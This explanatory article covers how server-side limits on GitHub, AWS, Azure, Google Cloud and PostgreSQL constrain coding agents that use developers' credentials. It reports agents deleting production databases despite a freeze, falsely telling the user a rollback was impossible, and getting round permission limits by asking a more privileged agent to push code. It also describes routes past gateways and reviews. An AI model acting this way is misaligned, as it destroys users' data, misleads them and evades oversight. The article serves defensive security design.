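# Server-side limits on what a coding agent can do with a developer's credentials

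## What is a server-side limit, and why does it matter when an agent holds a developer's credential?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, runs commands, installs packages, calls outside services and tries again when something fails, often for many steps before a person looks at the outcome. Claude Code, Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. An agent that runs on a developer's machine can usually use whatever keys, tokens and logins it finds there. An *inherited credential* is one that belongs to the developer but that the agent can use.

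A *server-side limit* is a rule enforced by the service that owns a resource, whichever program sends the request. For example, a code-hosting platform may reject direct pushes to a project's main branch, and a cloud provider may refuse to delete a database until someone clears a setting. Most of these rules are older than coding agents and were designed for hurried or careless people. They matter more now because they work the same way when an agent is using the developer's credential. *Client-side guardrails* are checks on the developer's machine or in the agent's software: a written instruction, a confirmation box, or a hook (a script that runs before an action and can block it).

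### The request arrives in the developer's name

How much an inherited credential exposes depends on how people use the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete to agents that start maintenance work on their own. Once an agent runs commands instead of proposing them, a mistake can reach the developer's machine, the build server and any connected service. If the developer reviews only the finished result instead of approving each step, a mistake can reach shared infrastructure and production, the live systems customers use. Most of the defences in the studies the paper reviews rely on a model's judgement, so a defence that doesn't is worth some attention.

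On a developer's machine, the developer chooses which credential the agent uses. AWS describes the usual setup in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (April 2026). A configuration file points to a stored profile, an environment variable or an explicit key, and the agent uses that credential to call the cloud. Developers often pick a credential they already have, which may be for their administrator role or even a production role.

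Those roles are deliberately broad. An administrator may delete anything in the company's storage because administrators know which storage is production and are expected to think before deleting it. An agent with the same role has the same permission without that judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds.

When a service receives a request, it verifies the key, looks up what that developer may do, and answers accordingly. Nothing in an ordinary request shows that an agent sent it, so the service cannot treat the agent differently from the developer. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson, August 2026), a post from the internet company Cloudflare, describes an invented engineer, Joe, under whose name thousands of bug tickets close in one afternoon. Joe has several background agents running in three sessions, and it takes half an hour to find the one at fault. Repairing the damage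 is also difficult, because Joe was closing tickets by hand that day and the ticketing system recorded all the changes under his name.

Giving an agent its own identity limits what it can do only if the developer's own key isn't available in the same environment. AWS recommends separate roles for agents, with narrower permissions than the equivalent human roles, but acknowledges that it relies on developers to use the right role. Cloudflare considered standalone agent accounts but decided against them because it thought they would create a second set of permissions to manage and make it harder to trace an agent's actions to the person responsible.

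### One request and the places where it can be stopped

AWS gives the example of an agent that analyses storage costs, mistakes frequently used production files for unused ones, and deletes them. A limit could stop that deletion on the developer's machine, at the storage service, or at a gateway between the two.

The weakest check on the developer's machine is a written instruction, such as "never delete production files," in the prompt or in an instruction file that the agent loads at the start of each session. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes such files as context rather than enforced configuration. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) likewise says that written security guidance biases what an agent produces but guarantees nothing.

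A permission rule is stronger than an instruction to the model, because the agent program enforces it whatever the model outputs. The program can ask for confirmation before a deletion or refuse to run it, and a company can lock some of these settings so that individual developers cannot change them. But Anthropic warns that a rule forbidding a shell command covers the form the agent usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program that the command runs. It directs users who need such a boundary to sandboxing, which restricts what a process can access, however the command is written. A good sandbox may well stop the deletion, but it protects only one installation on one machine, and the key can be used from anywhere.

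The next place to set a limit is the *gateway*, a server that a company runs between its agents and the services they use. Many gateways rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications call outside tools. Cloudflare's gateway is a portal in front of 27 MCP servers, up from 13 in April 2026. All of them began as read-only, but employees then asked for tools that could change things. Before allowing that, Cloudflare built WriteGuard, a layer that assigns each tool a risk tier, logs its use and can block a call before the tool runs. Cloudflare says it did not leave this to the client because client-side controls behave differently from one agent program to the next and users can disable them.

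At Cloudflare, merging code typically triggers a deployment, so the company wants a person involved. WriteGuard lets an agent read a proposed change and add a comment labeled with the agent's identity, but it blocks the merge tool, and Joe cannot turn that block off. However, WriteGuard only applies to calls that come through the portal. If Joe's laptop also held a GitLab token with merge rights, an agent could send the merge directly to GitLab, bypassing the block.

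A service generally cannot tell whether a request comes from a developer or from an agent using the developer's credentials. The main exception is for requests that come through MCP servers operated by AWS. AWS marks these requests in a way the caller cannot forge, and it shows customers how to write a policy that denies deletion whenever the mark is present. The exception is narrow because a coding agent also has a shell. If the agent runs the ordinary AWS command-line tool, the request goes straight to the storage service with the developer's credentials and no mark, so the policy does not apply.

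In that last case, the deletion goes through even though the service itself enforces the policy. Enforcement at the service is necessary, but the rule also must not depend on something that only one route supplies. If the role has no permission to delete, the deletion fails through both the shell and the MCP server. AWS also suggests removing shell access from agents that need only MCP tools, which would close the gap, but a coding agent is much less useful without a shell.

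### Checking every access, and knowing who asked

The underlying principle, known in computer security since the 1970s as *complete mediation*, is that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. The service that owns the object can do this, but a client or gateway cannot, because it checks only the traffic that passes through it.

The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Inherited credentials undermine this, because the service checks the agent's request against the developer's rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. When a user named that file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the request and found it authorised, but the compiler was acting with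 both its own authority and the user's, and could not state which one it meant to use.

A server-side limit applies whether Joe or his agent is acting, so the server doesn't need to tell them apart. A rule against direct pushes to the main branch, for example, blocks both of them. The drawback is that the rule also restricts Joe's own work. AWS notes the same drawback when a security team caps the permissions of a role that a developer shares with an agent.

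### Two interfaces to the same database

Cloud services commonly divide their operations between two interfaces, and a limit on one may have no effect on the other. The *control plane* handles calls that create, change or delete resources, such as a call to delete a database server. The *data plane* handles reads and writes to the data in those resources, such as an SQL statement that deletes every customer record. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* and Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* make much the same distinction.

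A server-side limit on managing a resource may not protect the data inside it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, offers locks that prevent anyone from deleting a database while the lock is in place, but Microsoft notes that they don't prevent people from deleting the data through queries. An agent could therefore empty every table without violating the lock. Managing the database (the control plane) and querying its data (the data plane) may also require different credentials, so what an agent can destroy depends partly on which credentials the developer has left within its reach.

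### Refusing, waiting and undoing

Server-side limits also differ in how they handle a request, and some refuse it. For example, if one resource in an Azure resource group has a delete lock, Azure blocks deletion of the whole group, including the resources without a lock. Refusal works even if nobody is paying attention at the time, as long as nobody has already removed the limit. An administrator's credential can sometimes be used to remove it, and in those cases an agent holding that credential can remove it too.

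Other limits hold the request until a second person agrees. A familiar example is *branch protection* combined with a *required review*. Branch protection is a set of conditions that a code-hosting platform places on changes to a named branch. A required review means that a change merges only after an account other than the author's approves it. AWS recommends the combination to guard against agents that send flawed changes toward production, but warns that reviewers who must approve everything begin to approve by reflex, and that an agent can produce changes faster than people can read them.

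The remaining limits allow the request but make it possible to undo the result. Under *soft delete*, the service hides a deleted resource and keeps it for a fixed time. Replit, a company whose platform lets people build and host software by talking to an AI agent, keeps a removed production database for seven days before erasing it. It can also restore a live database to an earlier moment within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan, according to Replit's guide to database recovery. The main appeal of these limits is that they don't get in anyone's way, but they work only if someone notices the loss in time and the copy survives the deletion. The second condition mattered when an agent deleted the production database of the software firm PocketOS.

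### A code freeze that nothing enforced

The best-known demonstration that an instruction doesn't limit what an agent can do also happened on Replit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reports that the agent had a standing directive to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to SaaStr's own account, there were eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent ran destructive commands against the live database and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

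Replit's configuration explains the incident better than the agent's statement that it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty, which much of the coverage, including Fortune's (July 2025), emphasised. The model produced that statement when Lemkin asked for an explanation, and it is poor evidence of the cause. At the time, Replit used a single database for development and for the live application, which SaaStr had not realised, so a command from a development session ran on real data. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr concluded that the platform could not then enforce a true one.

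A rollback restored the data, although the agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback could not work. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". A recovery function on Replit's side therefore saved the data, and the agent's false claim nearly kept Lemkin from trying it.

Two days later Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risk to their code. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

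The separation restricted the agent more than any instruction could. By November 2026, Replit's documentation stated that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them after the user approves. Because the user was also directing the agent, this step gives them a chance to reconsider but doesn't add an independent review.

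Replit could do this because it runs both the agent and the database. When a developer's agent works on a laptop with keys to half a dozen unrelated services, no single company runs both the agent and all of those services. Even on Replit, the arrangement covers only the databases that Replit manages. Some applications there connect to an outside database through a connection string stored among the project's secrets, and the database operator's rules determine whether an agent using that string can delete anything.

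## How do branch protection and required reviews limit what an agent can push or merge?

Replit could restrict its agent because it also ran the database. GitHub can't control an agent on a developer's laptop, but it keeps the shared copy of a project's code, and nobody can change that copy without sending GitHub a request.

Most software projects use Git, which records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. A branch is a named line of commits. Developers work on their own branches and build on a shared one, usually called main. Many companies deploy to customers from main. Pushing means sending commits from a laptop to GitHub. To get work into main, a developer usually opens a pull request, which proposes merging one branch into another, and colleagues read the differences before the merge. An agent with the developer's token can push, open pull requests and merge them.

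### What GitHub checks when a push or merge arrives

GitHub checks the account's permissions on the repository. An account with only read access cannot push. An account with write access can push to any branch, merge pull requests and delete branches, except where a rule forbids it. Most developers have write access to the code they work on.

GitHub also checks for a rule that covers the target branch. An administrator writes the rule for one branch name or for a pattern such as `*release*`, which covers release-2.3. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, every branch protection rule blocks deletions and force pushes by default. Unlike an ordinary push, which adds commits to the end of a branch, a force push replaces the branch's history with the sender's version and can drop commits that colleagues have already built on.

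An administrator has to turn on the other conditions. The main ones are a minimum number of approving reviews and a set of required *status checks*, which are results that test systems and other programs attach to a commit. GitHub accepts check results of "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "successful". Any account with write access can set the result of any check, unless the administrator has named the app whose results count. Without that restriction, an agent could report a pass for a test that never ran.

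Two changes can pass their tests separately but fail when combined. For example, one pull request might rename a function while another adds a call under the old name. GitHub's strict setting, the default for required checks, requires a branch to be up to date with main before merging, so that the tests run on the combined code. On a busy project, main may change again before those tests finish. A merge queue handles this by taking pull requests that have met the other conditions and testing each one on top of the latest main and everything ahead of it in the queue.

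Finally, the rule may not apply to the account. By default, a branch protection rule doesn't restrict people with admin permission on the repository or a custom role that lets them bypass it. A separate setting extends the rule to them.

### Four calls with one token

Suppose Joe, the engineer in Cloudflare's example, leaves a token with write access where his agent can use it. His team's only branch rule covers main and requires a pull request with one approval and a passing test run. The team ships fixes to customers on an older version from another branch, release-2.3, which has no rule.

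The agent first pushes its work to a new branch, fix-login. GitHub accepts the push because no rule covers that name. The team wants this because a mistake on a separate branch does little harm. A private repository on a paid plan can also have push rules, which apply to every branch and could block commits that change certain files, such as those that define deployments.

The agent then finds that its copy of main has diverged from GitHub's and force-pushes its own version. GitHub rejects the push because the rule on main blocks force pushes. An ordinary push would also fail because the rule requires a pull request.

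So the agent opens a pull request and immediately tries to merge it. GitHub refuses again because the pull request has no approval. The agent can wait for the tests to pass, but it can't approve the pull request with Joe's token because Joe's account opened it.

Last, the agent cleans up old branches and deletes `release-2.3`. The team considers that branch important, but GitHub accepts the deletion because write access includes deleting branches and no rule protects this one. A rule with the pattern `*release*` would have prevented it. The branch is easier to recover than a database because colleagues who worked on it probably still have its commits on their machines, but someone has to notice that it is gone.

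If Joe is a repository administrator and the team has kept the default exemption for administrators, the unapproved merge goes through. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan can't have protected branches.

### Rulesets and their bypass lists

GitHub's newer form of branch protection is the *ruleset*, a named list of rules that can cover branches or tags (fixed labels for particular commits, often releases). According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time, which makes the outcome hard to predict when two match. Several rulesets can apply together, and if their rules differ, GitHub enforces the strictest version.

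Organizations on the larger paid plans can also write rulesets that cover many repositories. In an example from GitHub, a repository's ruleset requires signed commits and three reviews. An older branch protection rule on the same branch requires two reviews and a linear history (no merge commits). The organization's ruleset blocks force pushes and requires one review. All of these restrictions apply to the branch, and the highest review requirement, three, is the one enforced. A repository's administrator can therefore add to the organization's rules but can't weaken them by writing a looser one.

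Rulesets also handle exemptions differently from branch protection. Each ruleset has a bypass list of the roles, teams or apps that may ignore it, so an administrator who isn't on the list has to follow the rule or change it. Bots were part of the reason for this design. When GitHub introduced rulesets, it explained that under branch protection a program that needed to skip the tests had to have admin access, far more power than it needed. A team can now exempt the bot from a ruleset that requires passing tests, while a second ruleset with an empty bypass list still requires it to use a pull request and blocks force pushes and deletions.

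The same arrangement would suit a coding agent with its own identity. An agent that uses Joe's token still gets whatever exemptions Joe has.

An administrator can temporarily disable a ruleset without deleting it. Anyone with read access, including an agent, can see which rulesets are active. An agent could use this to check which calls will fail before trying them, but it could also see on the same page which branches have no rule.

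GitLab also has protected branches. Its settings control which roles may push to a branch and which may merge into it, and force pushes are off by default. Only the paid plans include rules that require a number of approvals. On the free plan, colleagues can approve a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), but it can be merged without their approval.

### Whose approval counts

GitHub counts approvals from accounts with write permission. When an agent opens a pull request with Joe's token, GitHub treats Joe as the author, so a colleague must approve it whether or not Joe has read the change.

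A team can name *code owners*, the people responsible for certain files. If the team also turns on the option to require their review, a change to those files needs an owner's approval, no matter who else has approved it.

Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose Joe's colleague Ana approves his pull request, and the agent then pushes another commit. Under the basic settings, her approval stands and the new commit merges although she never saw it. If the team has turned on dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub records the changes Ana approved and withdraws her approval when the changes in the pull request no longer match. A new commit can cause this, and so can someone merging a related change into main. The setting is more useful with agents because an agent may respond to a review comment by pushing again within minutes.

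A related option requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. Without it, Joe's agent could add a commit to a pull request that Ana opened and then approve the pull request with Joe's token. Joe's approval would count because he didn't open the pull request. This option leaves older approvals in place, which is convenient on a large change with many reviewers. For teams worried about people slipping content into approved pull requests, GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals instead.

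Reviewers can also block a pull request by requesting changes. If the reviewer isn't available, anyone with write access, including Joe's agent, can dismiss that review unless the team has restricted who may do so. Dismissing the review doesn't count as an approval, but if another colleague has already approved the change, it may then be mergeable.

An agent with Joe's token can also approve Ana's pull request, and if Ana's agent wrote it, perhaps nobody has read it.

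### When the reviewer is Copilot

When a developer asks GitHub Copilot's cloud agent for a change, GitHub doesn't let that developer supply the required approval for the resulting pull request. Without this rule, the developer could approve the change alone, because the pull request's formal author is Copilot's account.

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and can choose which file paths Copilot may approve within a repository. New commits cancel Copilot's approval. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but that assessment alone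 doesn't affect merging.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. In a repository that requires one approval and has Copilot approvals switched on, Joe could ask Copilot's agent to write a change, have Copilot's reviewer approve it, and then merge it himself. GitHub mentions no exception for this case in its announcement. If there is none, the rule that stops Joe from approving the change no longer guarantees that a second person has looked at it.

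With the same setting, an agent on Joe's laptop can open a pull request as Joe, get Copilot's approval and merge with Joe's token, without any person taking part. If the team required two approvals, a colleague would also have to approve. A team could also let Copilot approve only certain changes, such as documentation, and require a person's approval for everything else. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a more cautious arrangement, in which Claude's findings neither approve nor block a pull request and branch protection still requires a code owner's approval.

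### What reviewers catch

The protection a required review gives depends on what the reviewers do. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests. All were in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). The researchers removed automated accounts that the data had labelled as people, and sorted the human comments with text-matching rules. The rules were right on 96.5% of the 800 comments that the researchers also labelled by hand.

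About 61% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%. People visibly took part in 15.9%. Some of that participation wasn't really review, since 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. The category for human review also includes remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

I would be careful about reading this as neglect of agents' work in particular.

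The study counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so its figures miss maintainers who read the code and approved it without commenting. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the rate of human participation was almost the same for the agents' 9,616 pull requests (30.1%) and the people's 5,574 (30.8%). But about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on the people's. The study doesn't separate projects that require a review from those that don't, so it can't show how often a required approval is a formality.

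*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds of back-and-forth for AI-generated code than for code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats this as a sign that a merge alone reveals little about the review behind it. The extra rounds could reflect more defects or more careful reading.

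Evidence about the defects themselves comes mostly from companies describing their own systems. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes that Claude produces about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. He describes several review agents, each with a narrow task, that examine every pull request. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% as Anthropic began requiring these agents to prove their findings. Anthropic also estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

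Clinton also describes a case in which a required human review stopped an agent. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents. It can read production logs, write documents and post messages, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix, which a person caught at review. The investigating agent's permissions were as narrow as intended, but it got around them by asking an agent with broader ones. The review still worked because it applied to the change, whichever agent sent it.

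Results at other companies differ. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write more than 80% of new code. Incidents rose roughly in proportion, which suggests each change was about as risky as before. Clinton cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell 35%. Neither company isolated the effect of review from everything else that changed.

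### Thirty thousand merges a day

There may be too much code for people to review carefully. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduces the company's chart in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026). Its highest day is 9 September, with 30,401 merges, so the September figure is closer to a peak than to an average. Still, at five minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

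Anthropic sorts its code by risk and requires human approval for every change only in some codebases. Elsewhere, agents can approve changes. The company logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes. A new review agent starts by posting comments that a person has to approve, and security staff try to slip malicious changes past it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar division of labour, with Claude checking style, bugs and tests while people review code that needs expert knowledge.

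Testing is under the same strain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's volume of automated test jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that it patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. A company in that position has a reason to run fewer tests before a merge and more afterwards, and to revert the changes that fail.

A merge rule is still useful in such a company. It preserves the history people need to reverse a bad change by blocking force pushes and deletions, which matters more when tests run late. It can also require named people to review changes to a few sensitive files and let other changes merge without review. But people could no longer assume that a change on main had passed every test or been read by a person, so any system that deploys from main would need its own check.

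GitHub no longer handles most of these merges. Willison's chart shows an in-house review system, Antique, replacing pull requests in Anthropic's main repository by mid-July, and the company has since replaced Git there with a system called Scion. Anthropic therefore has to maintain its own versions of GitHub's limits on pushes and merges, in software that Claude helped write.

### Approving a deployment

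On GitHub, a branch rule can require a change to deploy successfully to a test environment before it merges. A team can also protect the production environment, so that a deployment job pauses until a designated reviewer approves it. If Joe's agent merges a bad change, the job that would send it to customers still has to wait for that reviewer.

A reviewer's approval may cover less than it seems to. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives the example of a deployment file that only runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text descriptions, which are in other files. If a check confirms only that the deployment file hasn't changed since it was approved, someone can edit a description afterward so that the run grants permissions the reviewer never saw.

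Hossen measured how often this gap could arise in the history of 20 public repositories. Of 542 commits that changed a file the approved run reads, 296 (55%) left the approved file unchanged. All of these were ordinary development, not attacks. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to a configuration file lowered the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved file did not detect the change. Hossen chose the repositories to cover different ways one file can load another, so the 55% is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

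The same weakness affects rules based on file paths, including code ownership and the limits on which paths Copilot may approve. If the deployment file has an owner but the files it loads do not, an agent can change what the deployment does without the owner's approval.

Hossen's fix for deployments is to run exactly the commit the reviewer approved. A GitHub job records the commit that triggered it, and a job that fetches that commit deploys the code the reviewer saw. Some jobs instead fetch a branch by name after the approval and deploy whatever it contains by then. On a branch with thousands of merges a day, that will almost certainly include changes the reviewer never saw.

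## What stops an agent from deleting a database or a storage bucket?

Branch rules protect only code. An agent that finds a cloud login on the developer's laptop can delete the database the code depends on, often with one command.

Many companies keep their data in Amazon RDS, a service in which AWS runs a database server (an *instance*) for the customer. Suppose Joe's agent is clearing out old test databases and names the production instance by mistake. If the instance has *deletion protection*, a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off, RDS rejects the call. Otherwise, RDS deletes the instance. Manual snapshots (saved copies) survive, but the options in the agent's command determine whether RDS takes a final snapshot and whether it keeps the automated backups stored in the same region. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, a person deleting a database on the AWS website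 must first type "delete me", but the command-line tool doesn't ask for this.

### Which calls the clouds refuse

Other services on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have similar limits.

| Limit | Call refused | What the caller sees | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | Delete a database instance | An error | For production databases created on the website, but not from the command line |
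| DynamoDB deletion protection | Delete a table | An error ending "Disable deletion protection first" | No |
| Cloud SQL deletion protection | Delete a database instance | An error | Only for databases created on the website or with Terraform |
| Azure delete lock | Delete the locked resource or the group it belongs to | An error saying that a lock is in place | No, apart from groups that some Azure services create and lock themselves |
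| Google project lien | Delete a project | An error | No, though Google adds some liens automatically |
| CloudFormation termination protection | Delete a stack | An error saying that termination protection is on | No |
| S3 empty-bucket rule | Delete a bucket that contains files | An error saying that the bucket is not empty | Always |

The defaults for deletion protection matter because coding agents mostly work from the command line. According to AWS's *Settings for DB instances*, AWS turns protection on by default for production databases created on its website, but leaves it off for instances created with the command-line tool unless the caller asks for it. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* describes similar defaults for Cloud SQL, Google's equivalent of RDS. A database that an agent set up is therefore less likely to have protection than one a person set up on the website.

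DynamoDB is an AWS database service that stores data in tables and doesn't require customers to run a server. When deletion protection is on for a table, no caller can delete that table, whatever their permissions (AWS, 2023). AWS leaves the protection off by default because turning it on could disrupt customers' existing scripts, according to its *How to use deletion protection to enhance your Amazon DynamoDB table protection*.

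Aurora, AWS's own database engine, stores its data separately from the servers that answer queries. Deletion protection stops a caller from deleting the cluster, but AWS's *Deleting Aurora DB clusters and DB instances* explains that a caller can still delete every server in it. An agent could take the application offline this way, but the data would survive, and adding a new server would make it accessible again.

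On Google Cloud, deleting a project also deletes the Cloud SQL instances in it, even those with deletion protection. To prevent this, someone has to place a *lien* on the project, which blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien, according to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*. A lien blocks only the deletion of the project, so each instance still needs its own deletion protection.

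Azure's locks cover more, since a lock on a group of resources applies to everything in the group, including resources added later. But Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* lists many side effects, so an administrator may have good reasons to leave some resources unlocked. For example, if someone puts a delete lock on the group where Azure's backup service keeps its restore points, the service can't delete old ones, and backups start to fail.

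AWS CloudFormation creates a set of resources, called a *stack*, from a template, and deleting the stack normally deletes those resources. Termination protection blocks the deletion of a stack, but AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* notes that an update can still remove another stack nested inside it. An agent that removes the nested stack from the template and runs an update could therefore delete part of a system that it couldn't delete directly.

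S3, the AWS storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets and won't delete a bucket that still has files in it. This rule always applies, but it offers little protection because satisfying it means deleting the files, which are usually what matters. AWS's command-line tool has a `--force` option that deletes the files and then the bucket in one command.

That command fails if the bucket has versioning turned on, which makes S3 keep old copies of its files. According to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*, the old copies remain, so the bucket isn't empty. AWS can't restore a deleted bucket. If the bucket's name came from the shared pool, another customer can take it and may receive requests meant for the old bucket.

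### The container and its contents

Like the Azure locks described earlier, most of these settings protect the resource but not the data in it. If Joe's agent has the database password, it can delete the customer table by sending the production server the SQL command `DROP TABLE customers`, even with the instance's deletion protection on.

Deletion protection works better for DynamoDB, because deleting a table is a call to AWS that the setting covers. An agent with permission to change the data can still delete the records one by one.

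An Azure lock blocks only one of the two calls that can delete a shared folder in Azure's file storage. The call to Azure's management address fails, but the call to the storage account's own address still succeeds. Microsoft recommends using the management address, but an agent will probably use whichever call its tool makes. Google's file-storage service, Filestore, has a similar gap. Google Cloud says its deletion protection doesn't prevent the deletion of files or backups.

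A lock on a storage resource can sometimes protect the data inside it indirectly. For example, an Azure storage account has keys that give complete access to its data. A read-only lock on the account stops people from looking up those keys, so an agent that doesn't already have one can't get it this way. If a key is already in a file on the developer's laptop, the lock makes no difference.

### How a comparison emptied a live database

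In July 2026 an agent emptied a live database without setting out to delete anything. The database was hosted by Supabase, and the project used Prisma, a toolkit for defining a database's tables and querying them from code. This account comes from Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post.

The developer was using Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 to rework a personal website that compared tools. The agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to study the code, run commands, and fix problems with the site's content and database structure on its own. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* reports that Opus 5 also wrote the prompt that started the run.

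About ten minutes in, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. A *migration* is a file of SQL commands that changes that structure, for example by adding a column. To work out what structure a project's migrations should produce, Prisma replays them in a *shadow database*, a scratch database that it first wipes without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma wiped the live database and began rebuilding its tables from an outdated set of migrations.

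The wipe affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison setups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent noticed something was wrong, wrote that it had to stop and check the damage, and then told the developer it had destroyed the database.

When Antipov's report was published on 30 July, the developer had recovered only part of the data from backups. According to Adversa AI, the developer said in their last update that everything was back, after hours of work that included using another model, Gemini 3.6, to recover 96 pages. The developer described the site as a low-stakes test project. A business taking live orders would have had a much harder time.

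Deletion protection would not have helped, because the agent never asked Supabase to delete the database. Prisma wiped it through an ordinary database connection. A check on the developer's machine could easily have missed the command too, since a rule blocking commands with words such as "drop" or "reset" would have let `migrate diff` through.

### Prisma's account and the flag in the error message

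In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published by Prisma on 30 July, Madden (2026) blames such losses mostly on database tools, including earlier versions of Prisma. Madden leads the engineering team behind Prisma's open-source software, and the post promotes the next version, so criticizing the old tools also helps sell the new one.

Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so the developer has to supply an address. If the developer supplies a real database's address by mistake, Prisma erases that database. Prisma's documentation warned about this, but the program didn't prevent it.

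Madden also describes another incident, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. The tool stops with an error when a command of this kind would destroy data and nobody is there to confirm it, but the error message includes the instruction "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". Madden thinks the agent followed this instruction because it was trying to make the command succeed. The post doesn't reproduce the agent's session, but the explanation is plausible. Messages like this are written for developers, who are supposed to consider whether they want to lose the data.

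Prisma has since changed its software. If version 6.15 detects that an agent is running one of the most destructive commands, it refuses until a person consents. Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database. Its update command stops if a change would destroy data and lists what would be lost. A flag still lets the user go ahead, but only with the losses on the list. Each database also stores its schema version, and a migration won't run if the versions don't match. That should catch many cases where a settings file points to the wrong database.

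All these checks run in Prisma's program, so they are client-side guardrails. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process with the database password from opening its own connection and running any command.

### Limits inside the database

The database server can enforce its own limits. Every connection logs in as a database user, or *role*, and the server checks that role's rights whichever program sends the command. In PostgreSQL, the database that Supabase hosts, an ordinary role can't drop a table that belongs to another role. Reading, adding, changing and deleting rows each require a separate right, as does truncating a table, which empties it all at once.

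A company can use these rights to divide the work among several roles. The migration role owns the tables and can change or drop them. The application's role can read and write rows but can't drop or truncate tables. Joe and his agent get a role that can only read. If the agent on the Supabase project had connected with a read-only role, Prisma's attempt to wipe the database would have failed with a permission error.

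However, that developer wanted the agent to correct the site's content, which a read-only role can't do. With the application's role, the agent could have edited the content, and Prisma still couldn't have dropped the tables. But a role that can delete rows can delete all of them, with a command as short as `DELETE FROM users`. Prisma 8 can be set to reject a delete command that doesn't specify which rows to remove, but only for queries that go through Prisma. A company could also withhold delete permission on tables where the application never needs it, such as a record of payments.

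Some "read-only" settings also don't stop an agent from making changes. If a role has only the right to read, the server refuses every attempt to change the tables. PostgreSQL also lets an administrator make a role's sessions read-only by default, but the client can turn that default off with one command. Prisma 8 can mark a connection as read-only, but Prisma enforces this itself, so it doesn't restrict an agent that connects some other way. A read-only copy of the database, like the one Replit gives its agent, is a stronger limit because it doesn't accept changes from any role.

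The same approach works for other kinds of data. A delete lock on Azure's log storage service doesn't stop someone from purging the logs, so Microsoft advises taking away the role that allows purging.

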